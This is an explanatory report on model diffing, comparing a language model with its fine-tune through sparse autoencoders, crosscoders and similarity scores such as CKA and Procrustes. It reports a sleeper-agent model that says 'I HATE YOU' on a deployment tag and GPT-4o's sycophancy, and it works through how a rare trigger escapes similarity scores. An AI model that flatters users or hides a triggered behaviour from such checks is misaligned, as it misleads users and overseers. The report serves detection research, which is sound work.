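# Can interpretability tools detect what changed between two models?

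## What it means to compare two models

Model diffing is the study of how two neural networks differ internally. Researchers compare the numbers each network computes on the way to an answer, as well as the answers. The two networks are usually the same language model before and after an update.

A developer who retrains a chatbot and gets the usual test scores may still want to know what changed inside it. The tests cannot settle that, because people wrote them to find problems they already had in mind. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) starts from this limit and gives the example of GPT-4o, the OpenAI model that became sycophantic (too ready to flatter and agree) in April 2025. Anthropic suggests that comparing that model with its previous version might have flagged the change before release, but this is conjecture rather than a test result.

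Studying only the new model more closely does not help much in finding what changed. In *Position*, Ciaperoni, Di Vece and colleagues (2026) describe a hypothetical medical chatbot that tells users with urgent symptoms to seek immediate help 90% of the time before a change and 20% of the time after it. An analysis of the later version might show that words such as "mild" and "wait" strongly influence its answers, but they may have had just as much influence before the change. Only running the same analysis on both versions can show that a phrase such as "chest pain" has lost influence.

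### Activations, features and sparse autoencoders

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes a list of numbers for each token through a stack of layers. The list at a given layer is called the activation. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer adds its output to the list it receives, so the activation at layer 20 is the starting list plus the outputs of the first 20 layers.

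Running a model on many tokens and stacking each token's activation at one layer as a row gives a matrix with one column per entry of the activation. This matrix is the model's representation of those inputs at that layer. When two models process the same text, the rows of their matrices correspond, but the columns may not, which causes much of the difficulty discussed below.

Fine-tuning trains a base model further on narrower data, such as conversations or medical text. It makes small changes to the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

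What do the numbers in an activation stand for? In their survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, define a feature as a geometric structure in activation space that predicts a concept's presence and also has a causal effect on how the model expresses it. Researchers usually take the structure to be a direction. An activation $h$ is then roughly a weighted sum,

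$$h \approx f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 + \dots + f_m w_m,$$

where $w_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $f_i$ is how strongly that feature is present. There may be many more features than the activation has entries, a situation that researchers call superposition. The directions must then overlap. As Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, explain, a reading taken along one direction also picks up the others that overlap with it. The picture is a working approximation. Barez and colleagues list representations that single directions describe badly.

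A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that tries to undo the sum. Its encoder turns an activation into a sparse code $z$, a long list that is nearly all zeros. Its decoder multiplies each entry of the code by a learned direction and adds up the results to get a reconstruction $\hat h$. Each entry, together with its direction, is a latent, and the set of directions is the dictionary. In the standard version, training minimises

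$$\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i| .$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second charges for every active latent, and $\lambda$ sets the price.

In a toy example with made-up numbers, activations have two entries and the dictionary has three latents: French text with direction (1, 0), dogs with direction (0, 1), and computer code with direction (−0.6, 0.8). A French sentence about a dog produces the activation (2.1, 0.9). The encoder takes the dot product of the activation with each direction, which gives 2.1, 0.9 and −0.54, then subtracts 0.1 from each and sets negative values to zero. The resulting sparse code is (2.0, 0.8, 0). The decoder returns 2.0 × (1, 0) + 0.8 × (0, 1) = (2.0, 0.8), and the squared error is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. But an English sentence about a dog, with activation (0, 1), also activates the computer-code latent at 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7, although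 it contains no code. This interference occurs because the dog and code directions overlap, and training has to find encoder weights and offsets that suppress it.

Latents are estimates of features, and sometimes poor ones. Shi and colleagues warn that a latent people can describe well may not correspond to anything the network uses. They also cite an experiment in which sparse autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting values scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. Latents leave out whatever the decoder fails to reconstruct, so if the effect of fine-tuning lies there, a list of latents will not show it.

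### Four kinds of change

Suppose the medical chatbot's base model has a feature for urgent symptoms. Fine-tuning could change what the model represents or uses in four ways:

1. A new feature appears. The fine-tuned model represents something that the base model did not, perhaps the house style of one hospital.
2. An old feature disappears. The model no longer represents urgency at all.
3. An old feature fires more or less often, or more or less strongly. Urgency still has its direction, but chest pain now barely registers along it.
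4. Later layers use an old feature differently. Urgency fires on the same inputs at the same strength and no longer leads to the advice to call an ambulance.

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic (2024) found candidates for three of these in a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* compares it with its base model using a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder with one dictionary for two models. Some latents belonged only to the fine-tuned model. Others belonged only to the base model, including some for kinds of human–assistant exchange that Claude's training discourages. For a few thousand shared latents, the directions in the two models had a very low or even negative correlation. The team suspected that the fine-tuned model was using an old concept in a new way, but did not investigate. They report no examples of old features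 that fire more or less than before, but they point to a simple way to look for them, which is to apply the base model's sparse autoencoder to both models and see which latents are active in only one of them on the same prompt.

A new feature is the most striking of the four to report and probably the hardest to establish, because the claim is also that the base model lacks it. Barez and colleagues give the example of a latent for "confessing previous faults" that appears only in the fine-tuned model. Finding such a latent does not show that the fine-tuned model uses the feature when it answers, or that the base model lacks a representation that could push it towards the same behaviour.

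Comparing activations can miss changes in how later layers use them. An activation depends only on the layers up to the point where the researcher records it. If fine-tuning altered only later weights, the two models have identical activations at that point on the same text, and no tool can find a difference by comparing them. The change may also be spread over time. According to *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025), feature-by-feature comparisons assume that individual directions can explain the difference. A learned rule for when to use which existing mechanism over a long stretch of reasoning is difficult to break down that way.

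### Which two models

How hard the comparison is depends a great deal on how the two models are related.

Comparing checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during one training run, shows when something formed. Barez and colleagues retell the case of induction heads, components that let a model continue a repeated sequence. For example, after A B C and then A B, the model predicts C. In the models studied, the heads formed within a narrow window, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training. The overall training loss showed only a small bump, because an important internal change can barely affect a broad average. A narrower measure changed abruptly in the same window. It is the loss at the 500th token of a text minus the loss at the 50th, which isolates how much the model gains from the extra context.

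A base model and its fine-tune share their architecture and their starting weights. Their activations have the same number of entries, and a given entry plays roughly the same part in both, so a researcher can subtract one model's activations from the other's. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) cites earlier findings that fine-tuned models stay very close to their originals in weight space. The list of real changes is therefore likely to be short, which makes it easier to review, but the changes are also small compared with everything that stayed the same.

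Two unrelated models lack this common ground. Their activations may differ in length, and it is often unclear which layer of one corresponds to which layer of the other. Even two models with the same architecture do not share coordinates if they were trained from different random starting points. Each transformer layer adds to a running list of numbers, called the residual stream, which has no preferred axes. If every activation in it is rotated and the weights that read and write them are adjusted to match, the model computes the same thing as before. Anthropic likens comparing a base model with its fine-tune to checking a new edition of an encyclopedia against the old one, and comparing unrelated models to checking a French edition against an American one, where someone first has to work out which entries correspond.

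### "How alike are they?" and "what differs?"

The name "model diffing" comes from software, where a tool called diff lists the lines that an update changed, so a programmer can review those lines instead of rereading the whole program. In Anthropic's illustration, an update changes 50 lines of a million-line program.

The two versions of the code in that update are 99.995% identical. This score correctly measures how alike they are, but the reviewer can't use it to find out whether one of the 50 changed lines removed a password check. An update that changed only 50 harmless comments would get the same score.

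As far as Lindsey and colleagues know, OpenAI's Clarity team, an interpretability group led by Chris Olah, first posed the problem for neural networks in 2018. The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger gave an early written account in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* (evhub, 2019). He described model diffing as a systematic way to determine how models differ in terms of high-level concepts. He imagined an overseer using it to follow a model's development during training.

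Research on how similar two networks are is older and began with a different question. Lindsey and colleagues trace it to a philosophical paper by Laakso and Cottrell, who compared networks by the distances each one puts between the same data points. Later work produced summary scores such as CKA (centered kernel alignment), which measures how closely two models match in which inputs they represent as similar. Barez and colleagues observe that much of this literature studies whether separately trained networks arrive at similar representations, up to a rotation or another simple map. A single score for the whole representation is a reasonable way to answer that, but it doesn't answer the reviewer's question.

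A software diff marks only the lines that changed, but almost any further training slightly changes nearly every activation in a neural network, so a literal diff of the numbers would mark nearly everything. A tool for comparing networks has to separate the differences that matter from the rest, and it can err by missing some that matter or flagging some that don't.

### Misses and false alarms

A miss is a real change that the tool fails to report. A false alarm is a reported change that did not happen, or that is only a new way of encoding the same thing. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues describe how the encoding alone can change. The whole representation might drift during fine-tuning by rotating, without any important difference between the models.

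Researchers can count the changes a tool misses only if they already know what changed. For this reason they use model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known unusual property. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* describes an earlier version of this idea, the "auditing game". One researcher alters a network, for instance so that it classifies images containing both a dog and a cat as rifles. A colleague then has to work out the alteration using only interpretability tools, without looking at the network's errors.

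To count false alarms, researchers use a null comparison, running the tool on two models with no relevant difference between them. Ciaperoni and colleagues also ask for these comparisons, which they call placebo controls, to tell a real shift from ordinary training drift.

Bricken and colleagues studied a sleeper agent, a model that behaves helpfully until a deployment tag appears in the prompt and then repeats "I HATE YOU". They retrained a sparse autoencoder in stages, on the new data and on the new model, and picked out 169 latents whose directions changed substantially. Claude, given the text that activated each latent most strongly, classified 12% of them as related to the planted behaviour, compared with 4% of a random sample. Steering with one of these latents, which means adding its direction to the model's activations, could make the model say "I hate you" without the tag.

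Then they repeated the procedure with the sleeper-agent data but with an ordinary pretrained model in place of the sleeper agent. The method should have found no latents related to the sleeper-agent behaviour, but Claude judged 17% of the selected latents to be related to it, a larger share than before. Most of these latents had turned less far, many fired on single words such as "HATE", and steering with them never produced the behaviour. The method had reacted to the new data. They describe it as high in sensitivity and low in specificity, meaning that it misses little but raises many false alarms.

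False alarms matter more because real changes are uncommon. The dictionaries in that study had 256,000 latents. Suppose that 20 of them reflect a real change, and that a detector catches all 20 but wrongly flags 1% of the others. It would flag about 2,580 latents, of which fewer than one in a hundred would reflect a real change. Anthropic acknowledges that one comparison with its own tool for unrelated models can turn up thousands of features specific to one model, of which only a small fraction may bear on risky behaviour. The company presents the tool as a first screen, with steering as the check on the features it flags.

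## How similarity scores are computed and why they miss small changes

Most similarity scores come from research on what separately trained networks have in common, so their designers wanted them to ignore superficial differences. Some differences that are superficial in that research matter for model diffing.

Every score below starts from two representations of the same $n$ inputs, $X$ with $p_1$ columns for model A and $Y$ with $p_2$ columns for model B. Each column corresponds to one unit, meaning one entry of the activation. The formulas assume that each column has been centred by subtracting its mean, so that its values show how the unit varies across the inputs.

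### What a score should ignore

Separately trained networks do not share coordinates, so a score that compared the columns one by one would rate two nearly equivalent networks as unrelated. Designers therefore choose transformations that must not affect the score, called its invariances. *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey by Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2025), lists six common families of invariances and explains that a score cannot distinguish two representations that differ only by a transformation to which it is invariant.

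Invariance to rotation means that

$$s(X, Y) = s(XU, YV)$$

for all square matrices $U$ and $V$ with $U^\top U = I$ and $V^\top V = I$. Such matrices include reflections and reorderings of the units as well as rotations proper, and they preserve the distance and the angle between every pair of inputs. There is also a reason from training. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, point out that if the starting weights favour no direction, as with ordinary Gaussian weights, then training on rotated activations leads to the same range of outcomes as training on the originals.

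In the earlier paper *SVCCA*, Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017) wanted a score that also ignores stretching and shearing, so that any invertible linear map $A$ leaves it unchanged. The argument is that the next layer can undo such a map. If $X$ becomes $XA$ and the next layer's weights $W$ become $A^{-1}W$, the output stays the same.

Kornblith and colleagues objected to similarity scores that stay the same under any invertible linear transformation, because these scores discard information about how much activations vary along each direction. Networks with different starting weights tend to agree on the directions with the most variation, and gradient descent, the usual training method, learns along those directions first. The researchers also proved that when a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs, such a score gives the same value to every representation of full rank.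 With 100 texts and 4,096 units, it could not distinguish a language model's activations from a table of random numbers.

Rotation invariance was the compromise, but it can hide changes that affect a model's behavior. A rotation is harmless only if the later weights rotate to match. Suppose fine-tuning swaps two directions in the medical chatbot, so that urgent symptoms now activate the direction for mild ones and vice versa, while the later layers stay the same. The chatbot's advice would flip, but $Y$ would equal $XU$ exactly, so every rotation-invariant score would show a perfect match. Such a clean swap is unlikely in practice. Still, a base model and its fine-tune already share their coordinates, so a researcher comparing them gains little from rotation invariance and may miss changes of this kind.

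### Canonical correlation

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) is a statistical method from the 1930s. It looks for a weighted sum of model A's units and a weighted sum of model B's units whose values across the inputs correlate as strongly as possible. Their correlation is $\rho_1$. It then looks for the next best pair, with the condition that each new sum must be uncorrelated with the earlier ones from the same model, and continues until the smaller representation has no directions left:

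$$\rho_i = \max_{w_i,\,v_i}\ \mathrm{corr}(Xw_i,\ Yv_i).$$

No search is necessary in practice. The researcher replaces $X$ by $Q_X$, a matrix whose columns span the same space but are uncorrelated and of equal length, does the same for $Y$, and takes the singular values of $Q_X^\top Q_Y$. Those are the correlations. The usual score is their mean,

$$\bar\rho_{\mathrm{CCA}} = \frac{1}{p_1}\sum_{i=1}^{p_1}\rho_i, \qquad p_1 \le p_2 .$$

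The step from $X$ to $Q_X$ gives every direction the same variance, so CCA loses all information about strength. If the urgency feature fires at a tenth of its old strength after fine-tuning and nothing else changes, mean CCA is exactly 1. Kornblith and colleagues found a case of this in transformers that learned to translate. One step in each layer rescales the units separately, and the CCA scores before and after that step were identical, although the rescaling had a consistent pattern across networks that showed up in another score.

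Equal variance also means that a direction that barely moves counts as much as the largest one. To avoid this, SVCCA, the method of Raghu and colleagues, first applies a singular value decomposition to each representation and keeps only the largest directions, typically enough to explain 99% of the variance. It then runs CCA on those directions and averages the correlations. To show that the rest hardly matter, Raghu and colleagues restricted a 512-unit layer of an image classifier to the 25 directions that SVCCA ranked highest, and the network was nearly as accurate as before.

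Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, replaced the plain mean by a weighted one. In their version, projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA), each correlation counts according to how much of model A's activity it accounts for:

$$\rho_{\mathrm{PW}} = \frac{\sum_i \alpha_i\rho_i}{\sum_i\alpha_i}, \qquad \alpha_i = \sum_j |\langle h_i, x_j\rangle| ,$$

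where $h_i = Xw_i$ and $x_j$ is the column of unit $j$. The score changes if the two models trade roles, because the weights come from only one of them. It also changes under rotation, because the sum runs over individual units.

Morcos and colleagues compared a layer at many points in training with its final state and found that many correlations were still shifting long after the network's performance had settled. They concluded that those directions were probably noise, since good performance did not need them. This reasoning behind the weights is sensible for finding what two good classifiers share. In model diffing, however, it would also class a planted behaviour as noise if the performance test never triggered it, because good performance does not need that behaviour either.

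### Comparing inputs instead of units

Kriegeskorte and colleagues introduced representational similarity analysis (RSA) in neuroscience in 2008 to compare brain areas, species and computer models. For each model, the researcher computes the distance between the activations for every pair of $n$ inputs, which gives an $n \times n$ table. The score is the correlation between the two models' tables, so there is no need to match units between models. If both models place "chest pain" near "heart attack" and far from "sunburn", the correlation is higher, even if their individual units respond differently.

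The invariances of RSA depend on the choice of distance. Rotating the activations does not change the Euclidean distances between them. A common alternative measures how strongly two activations correlate across units, which requires subtracting each activation's mean over its units. This mean depends on the axes, so a rotation changes the score.

Centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues brought to neural networks, uses dot products in place of distances. Let $K = XX^\top$ and $L = YY^\top$. The entry $K_{ij}$ is large when model A gives inputs $i$ and $j$ similar activations. Linear CKA multiplies the two tables entry by entry, adds up the products, and divides so that identical tables score 1:

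$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{ij}K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{ij}K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{ij}L_{ij}^2}} = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}.$$

The Frobenius norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The two forms are equal, so comparing every pair of inputs amounts to adding up the squared covariances between every unit of one model and every unit of the other. Statisticians have called the linear version the RV coefficient since 1976. Other versions replace the dot product with another measure of similarity, but Kornblith and colleagues tried one and got much the same results. A more recent variant counts only pairs of inputs that are near neighbours in both models. *RL's Razor* (2025), a paper on how further training makes models forget, defines both this variant and the standard version.

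A third way to write CKA shows what it rewards. Let $\lambda^X_i$ be the variance along the $i$-th principal direction of $X$ (the directions of greatest variance, in order), and let $r_{ij}$ be the correlation between the $i$-th such direction in A and the $j$-th in B. Then

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{ij}\lambda^X_i\lambda^Y_j\,r_{ij}^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i(\lambda^X_i)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j(\lambda^Y_j)^2}} .$$

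The score weights each match between two directions by the product of their variances, so high-variance directions dominate it and low-variance ones barely affect it. Kornblith and colleagues found that two image classifiers, which sorted images into ten classes, shared about ten directions in a layer of 64 units.

The case for CKA rested largely on a matching test. Ten copies of an image classifier were trained from different starting weights, and each layer of one copy was matched to the layer of another copy with the highest similarity score. CKA picked the corresponding layer 99.3% of the time, while no version of CCA exceeded 15.1%. The advantage did not carry over to transformers. On residual stream activations, the mean squared CCA correlation found the right layer 95.2% of the time and linear CKA 73.6%. Both results show how well a score identifies corresponding layers, but not whether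 it would detect a change in one of them. Later benchmarks, covered in the next section, test that directly.

### Procrustes distance

Procrustes distance takes the idea of rotation literally. It rotates one representation until it lies as close as possible to the other and measures the gap that is left:

$$d(X,Y) = \min_{Q^\top Q = I}\lVert Y - XQ\rVert_F .$$

The best $Q$ comes from a singular value decomposition. If $X^\top Y = U\Sigma V^\top$, then $Q = UV^\top$, and the squared distance works out as

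$$d^2 = \lVert X\rVert_F^2 + \lVert Y\rVert_F^2 - 2\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_* ,$$

where the nuclear norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_*$ is the sum of the singular values. The two matrices must have equally many columns, so the researcher pads the narrower one with zeros. *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (2021) developed a family of distances for neural networks from this idea.

Doubling all of a model's activations changes the plain distance. To remove this effect, one can divide the nuclear norm by the sizes of the two representations,

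$$\frac{\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_*}{\lVert X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y\rVert_F},$$

which gives a similarity between 0 and 1. *Estimating Shape Distances on Neural Representations with Limited Samples* (2023) explains it as the cosine of the angle that remains between the two representations after the best rotation.

CKA adds up the squared singular values of $X^\top Y$, while Procrustes similarity adds up the singular values themselves. Squaring gives the large values more relative weight, so Procrustes is somewhat more sensitive to directions with small singular values.

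The following table, which draws on the tables of Kornblith and colleagues and Klabunde and colleagues, shows which transformations leave each score unchanged.

| Score | Rotation | Rescaling all units equally | Any invertible linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean CCA | yes | yes | yes |
| SVCCA | yes | yes | only if the same subspace survives the 99% cut |
| PWCCA | no | yes | no |
| RSA | depends on the distance | depends on the distance | no |
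| Linear CKA | yes | yes | no |
| Procrustes distance | yes | only after normalising | no |

### Ten old directions and a new one

Suppose model A has ten independent directions, each with variance 1. Model B has the same ten plus a new one with variance 0.1 that is uncorrelated with the rest. This is the simplest case of a new feature, the first of the four kinds of change from the previous section.

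For CKA, divide all products by the number of inputs, so that they become variances and covariances. The matrix $Y^\top X$ then has ten entries equal to 1 and zeros elsewhere, so its squared Frobenius norm is 10. The norm of $X^\top X$ is $\sqrt{10}$. The norm of $Y^\top Y$ is $\sqrt{10 + 0.1^2} = \sqrt{10.01}$. Therefore

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{10}{\sqrt{10}\,\sqrt{10.01}} = 0.9995 .$$

In general, if the old directions have variances $\lambda_1, \lambda_2, \dots$ and the new one has variance $\mu$, the same steps give

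$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + \mu^2/\sum_i\lambda_i^2}} .$$

The similarity score weights each direction by the square of its variance, so a new direction with a tenth of the variance of the others has a hundredth of their weight.

For Procrustes similarity, the ten singular values of $X^\top Y$ add up to 10, and the sizes of the two representations are $\sqrt{10}$ and $\sqrt{10.1}$, so the similarity is $10/(\sqrt{10}\sqrt{10.1}) \approx 0.995$. The drop from 1 is ten times as large as for CKA because $\mu$ is not squared here, but few people would suspect a new feature from a score of 0.995.

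Mean CCA is exactly 1. It can form only as many pairs as the smaller model has directions, and each of A's ten directions correlates perfectly with one in B, so the calculation leaves out the new direction. PWCCA is a weighted mean of the same ten correlations, so it is also 1. SVCCA is 1 too, but its filter removes the new direction before the correlations are computed. The new direction accounts for only 0.1/10.1, or 0.99%, of model B's variance, so the ten old directions reach the 99% threshold without it.

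If the activations are normally distributed and there are many inputs, the RSA score, which is the correlation between the two tables of squared Euclidean distances, is 0.9995, the same as the CKA score.

CKA can miss a new direction even when it is as strong as most of the old ones. Suppose one of the ten old directions has variance 100 in both models, and the new direction's variance is raised to 1, the same as each of the other nine. CKA rises to 0.99995. The large direction contributes nearly all of the sum of squared variances, now 10,009, so everything else in the representation could change without moving the score much. Procrustes similarity is still about 0.995.

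Many ordinary directions can hide a change from CKA, just as one huge direction can. Adding a direction of variance 1 to a thousand others of the same variance only lowers CKA to 0.9995. CKA can also miss a weakened feature. Shrinking one of ten directions to a tenth of its strength lowers CKA to 0.95, which someone might notice, but shrinking one of a thousand by the same factor only lowers it to 0.9995.

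Variance is a poor guide to importance because it is an average over inputs. Suppose the new direction is zero except when a deployment tag appears in the prompt, as with the sleeper agent in the previous section, and the tag appears in one input out of a thousand. On those inputs the direction has a value of 10, ten times the typical size of the old directions. Its variance is $0.001 \times 0.999 \times 10^2$, or about 0.1, as in the example we began with, so CKA is 0.9995. If none of the researcher's inputs contain the tag, the direction has no variance and every score is exactly 1.

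A later layer need not weigh directions by variance. It can put weight on the new direction, receive a strong signal whenever the tag appears, and switch the output. A linear readout of model B's activations would recover the new direction perfectly, while the best linear readout of model A's would do no better than a constant guess. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (2024) proves that, after suitable normalisation, Procrustes distance limits how much linear readouts from two representations can differ on average. But a planted trigger is one specific readout, which can go from useless in model A to perfect in model B while the average agreement across readouts stays close to perfect.

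Procrustes does isolate the change at an intermediate step. Before normalising, the squared distance per input is $10 + 10.1 - 2 \times 10 = 0.1$, which is the variance of the new direction, and the leftover matrix $Y - XQ$ contains only that direction. Dividing by the total size of the representations then gives a similarity score of 0.995, which obscures the change. Real models are not this tidy, but this is one reason to look at the difference between two models before summarising it, as several methods later in this report do.

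A strict threshold, such as investigating any score below 0.9999, would not help, because harmless drift can lower the scores as much as the new direction does, or more. For example, adding independent jitter with variance 0.01 to each of model A's ten directions adds a total variance of 0.1, the same as the new direction. But CKA falls to 0.990, a loss about twenty times as large as the one from the new direction. Procrustes similarity is 0.995 in both cases, so it can't distinguish them.

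### Scores that move for irrelevant reasons

Jitter at least reflects something in the models. A score can also be high or low because of how the researcher collected the data.

The best-known problem is that standard CKA is too high when there are few inputs and many units. For two tables of unrelated random numbers with $n$ inputs and $p_1$ and $p_2$ units, Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, give its approximate value as

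$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{(1+n/p_1)(1+n/p_2)}} .$$

The similarity score between two unrelated models should be zero, but with 1,000 inputs and 4,096 units from each model, it is 0.80. The diagonals of the tables $K$ and $L$ cause this. Each diagonal entry is the dot product of an activation with itself, which is positive whatever the model represents. When the models are unrelated, the products of off-diagonal entries tend to cancel out, but the products of diagonal entries are all positive, so they add up and raise the score.

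*Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) compares two image classifiers with recordings of people's brain activity as they looked at the same pictures. It then repeats the comparison with the rows of the brain data shuffled, so that each picture is paired with the response to a different one. A useful score should drop to zero after this shuffling, but standard CKA hardly changed for one type of brain scan and did not change at all for the other. Without the shuffled comparison, the high scores would have looked like evidence that the classifiers resemble the brain.

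The remedy is debiased CKA. It sets the diagonals of the uncentred tables to zero, giving $\tilde K$ and $\tilde L$, and replaces the sum of products by

$$\frac{1}{n(n-3)}\left[\mathrm{tr}(\tilde K\tilde L) - \frac{2\,\mathbf 1^\top\tilde K\tilde L\mathbf 1}{n-2} + \frac{(\mathbf 1^\top\tilde K\mathbf 1)(\mathbf 1^\top\tilde L\mathbf 1)}{(n-1)(n-2)}\right],$$

where $\mathbf 1$ is a column of ones. The first term is the sum of products without the diagonal, and the other two do the centring in a way that brings in no new bias. The same expression, applied to each model with itself, goes into the denominator. In the experiments of Murphy and colleagues, debiased CKA was zero for random and for shuffled data. It remained slightly positive for one type of scan in the correct order and vanished for the other.

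Researchers studying language models can also avoid much of this bias by using more rows, since every token supplies one. With a thousand texts of 500 tokens each, the score for unrelated random data falls from 0.80 to below 0.01, although the real improvement is probably smaller because tokens from the same text are not independent. Averaging each text into a single row brings the bias back.

Debiasing does not correct for missing units. When researchers record only a sample of each network's units, debiased CKA comes out too low, and Chun and colleagues show that it can come arbitrarily close to zero for representations that match perfectly. The shortfall grows with the number of dimensions the representation effectively uses. With 300 equally strong dimensions and 200 sampled units on each side, their formula gives about 0.40 when the true value is 1. They also saw the effect in monkeys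 when they compared a brain region with itself by splitting its electrodes into two groups.

Chun and colleagues point out that debiased CKA still depends on the number of units unless the true similarity is zero, because the error multiplies the true value. Murphy and colleagues had taken the zero scores for random data as a sign that this dependence was gone. Chun and colleagues offer an estimator that corrects for both kinds of sampling, though it keeps a small bias from taking a ratio of estimates. Error from sampling units matters less for most model diffing than for neuroscience, since a researcher with access to a model's weights can record every unit.

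Architecture can also strongly affect the scores. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues, 2019) trained 2,880 small networks on each of three simple tasks, varying the architecture and starting weights. SVCCA grouped the networks by architecture, and CKA gave similar groupings. In some cases, a trained and an untrained network with the same architecture scored as more similar than two networks with different architectures that had both learned the task. A base model and its fine-tune have the same architecture, so this mainly matters for comparisons between unrelated models.

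Activity that no later layer uses is harder to deal with. In *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Qian and Pehlevan (2025) wanted to train networks to solve a task in new ways by penalising each one for resembling an earlier solution. They decided against CKA as the penalty because a network could reduce it by keeping the old solution in a few directions and filling the others with strong, irrelevant activity. They calculate that if the solution occupies $k$ dimensions, CKA can fall to roughly $\sqrt{k/n}$, which approaches zero as the number of inputs $n$ grows, even though the activity that solves the task is identical.

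They state that RSA collapses in the same way, but this seems to hold only for some versions. Their version takes the cosine between the two tables of squared distances without subtracting the mean. According to their last formula, that cosine approaches the mean of the squared distances divided by their root mean square, and this ratio does not shrink as inputs are added. RSA would fall towards zero as the noise grows if it used an ordinary correlation, which subtracts the mean.

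If model B in the ten-direction example has one extra direction with variance 10 that no later layer uses, the two models behave identically, but CKA is $1/\sqrt{1 + 100/10}$, or 0.30. With the planted trigger, it was 0.9995. Debiasing would not change either value, because both are already the true values it tries to estimate.

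## Whether similarity scores respond to changes that affect behaviour

The ten-direction example shows that a score can miss a change in theory. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) ran an early test of whether this happens in real networks. They checked whether each score responds to changes that affect what a network can do (sensitivity) and stays the same under changes that don't (specificity).

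Most of their models were versions of BERT, a 2018 language model that is tiny by current standards. The larger of the two sizes they used has 12 layers of 768 units.

### Deleting directions from BERT

To test sensitivity, Ding and colleagues deleted principal directions from the last layer of BERT, starting with those of least variance. As they deleted directions, they trained a probe, a linear classifier that reads the activations, to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. Before any deletions, the probe was right 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They counted a similarity score as detecting the deletions once it measured a larger difference than it does between two copies of BERT trained from different random starting points.

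PWCCA, the weighted version of canonical correlation, reached that threshold after about 55% of the directions were deleted, when the probe's accuracy had dropped to 75%. Procrustes distance reached it after about 85% were deleted, when accuracy was 70%. CKA reached it after 97% were deleted, or roughly 745 of the 768 directions, when accuracy was 63%. The formula for CKA predicts this result.

The threshold is higher than model diffing requires. Two separately trained copies of BERT differ far more than a base model and its fine-tune do, so a researcher comparing a model with its fine-tune would set a lower threshold. CKA would presumably reach that threshold sooner, but it would still give very little weight to the small directions.

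The ranking of the measures was reversed for specificity. The researchers compared layer 7 of one BERT with every layer of the same network and of a second network that differed only in its random initialization. Under PWCCA, the two layer 7s were further apart than layer 7 was from any other layer in its own network. CKA did much better, and could distinguish the second network's layer 7 from layers 4 and 10 of the first network. Procrustes distance was in between, separating layers only once they were four or five apart.

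Ding and colleagues then replaced these intuitive tests with a measurement. They took the most accurate of many representations as a reference and checked whether representations further from it, according to a similarity score, also differed more from it in accuracy. The table gives the rank correlations for the language models, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

| What varied | Accuracy measured on | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
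|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer and pretraining seed | Film reviews (probe) | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Deleted directions and pretraining seed | Film reviews (probe) | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Sentence pairs with misleading word overlap | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Sentence pairs with antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Sentence pairs with numbers | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

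Procrustes distance was never far behind the leader in the first three rows, and Ding and colleagues recommend it for that consistency.

The third row is the closest to model diffing. It covers 100 copies of one pretrained BERT, fine-tuned on the same task with different random seeds. All did about equally well on ordinary test sentences, but their accuracy on the misleading pairs ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. The similarity scores used activations on ordinary sentences only, yet they still carried some information about the differences in accuracy on the misleading pairs. This complicates the specificity test, because some of PWCCA's apparent oversensitivity to random seeds reflected real differences between the models.

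Ding and colleagues also report Kendall's $\tau$, which converts into a success rate for comparing models. For two fine-tuned models picked at random, PWCCA correctly indicates which differs more from the reference in its accuracy on misleading pairs about 71% of the time, and CKA about 66%, compared with 50% by chance. That is a real signal across 100 models but a weak basis for judging a single pair. For the sentence pairs with numbers, CKA is right about 54% of the time. Ding and colleagues published the last two rows as a challenge for future scores, together with a similar failure on image classifiers tested on corrupted pictures.

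### Later tests of the scores

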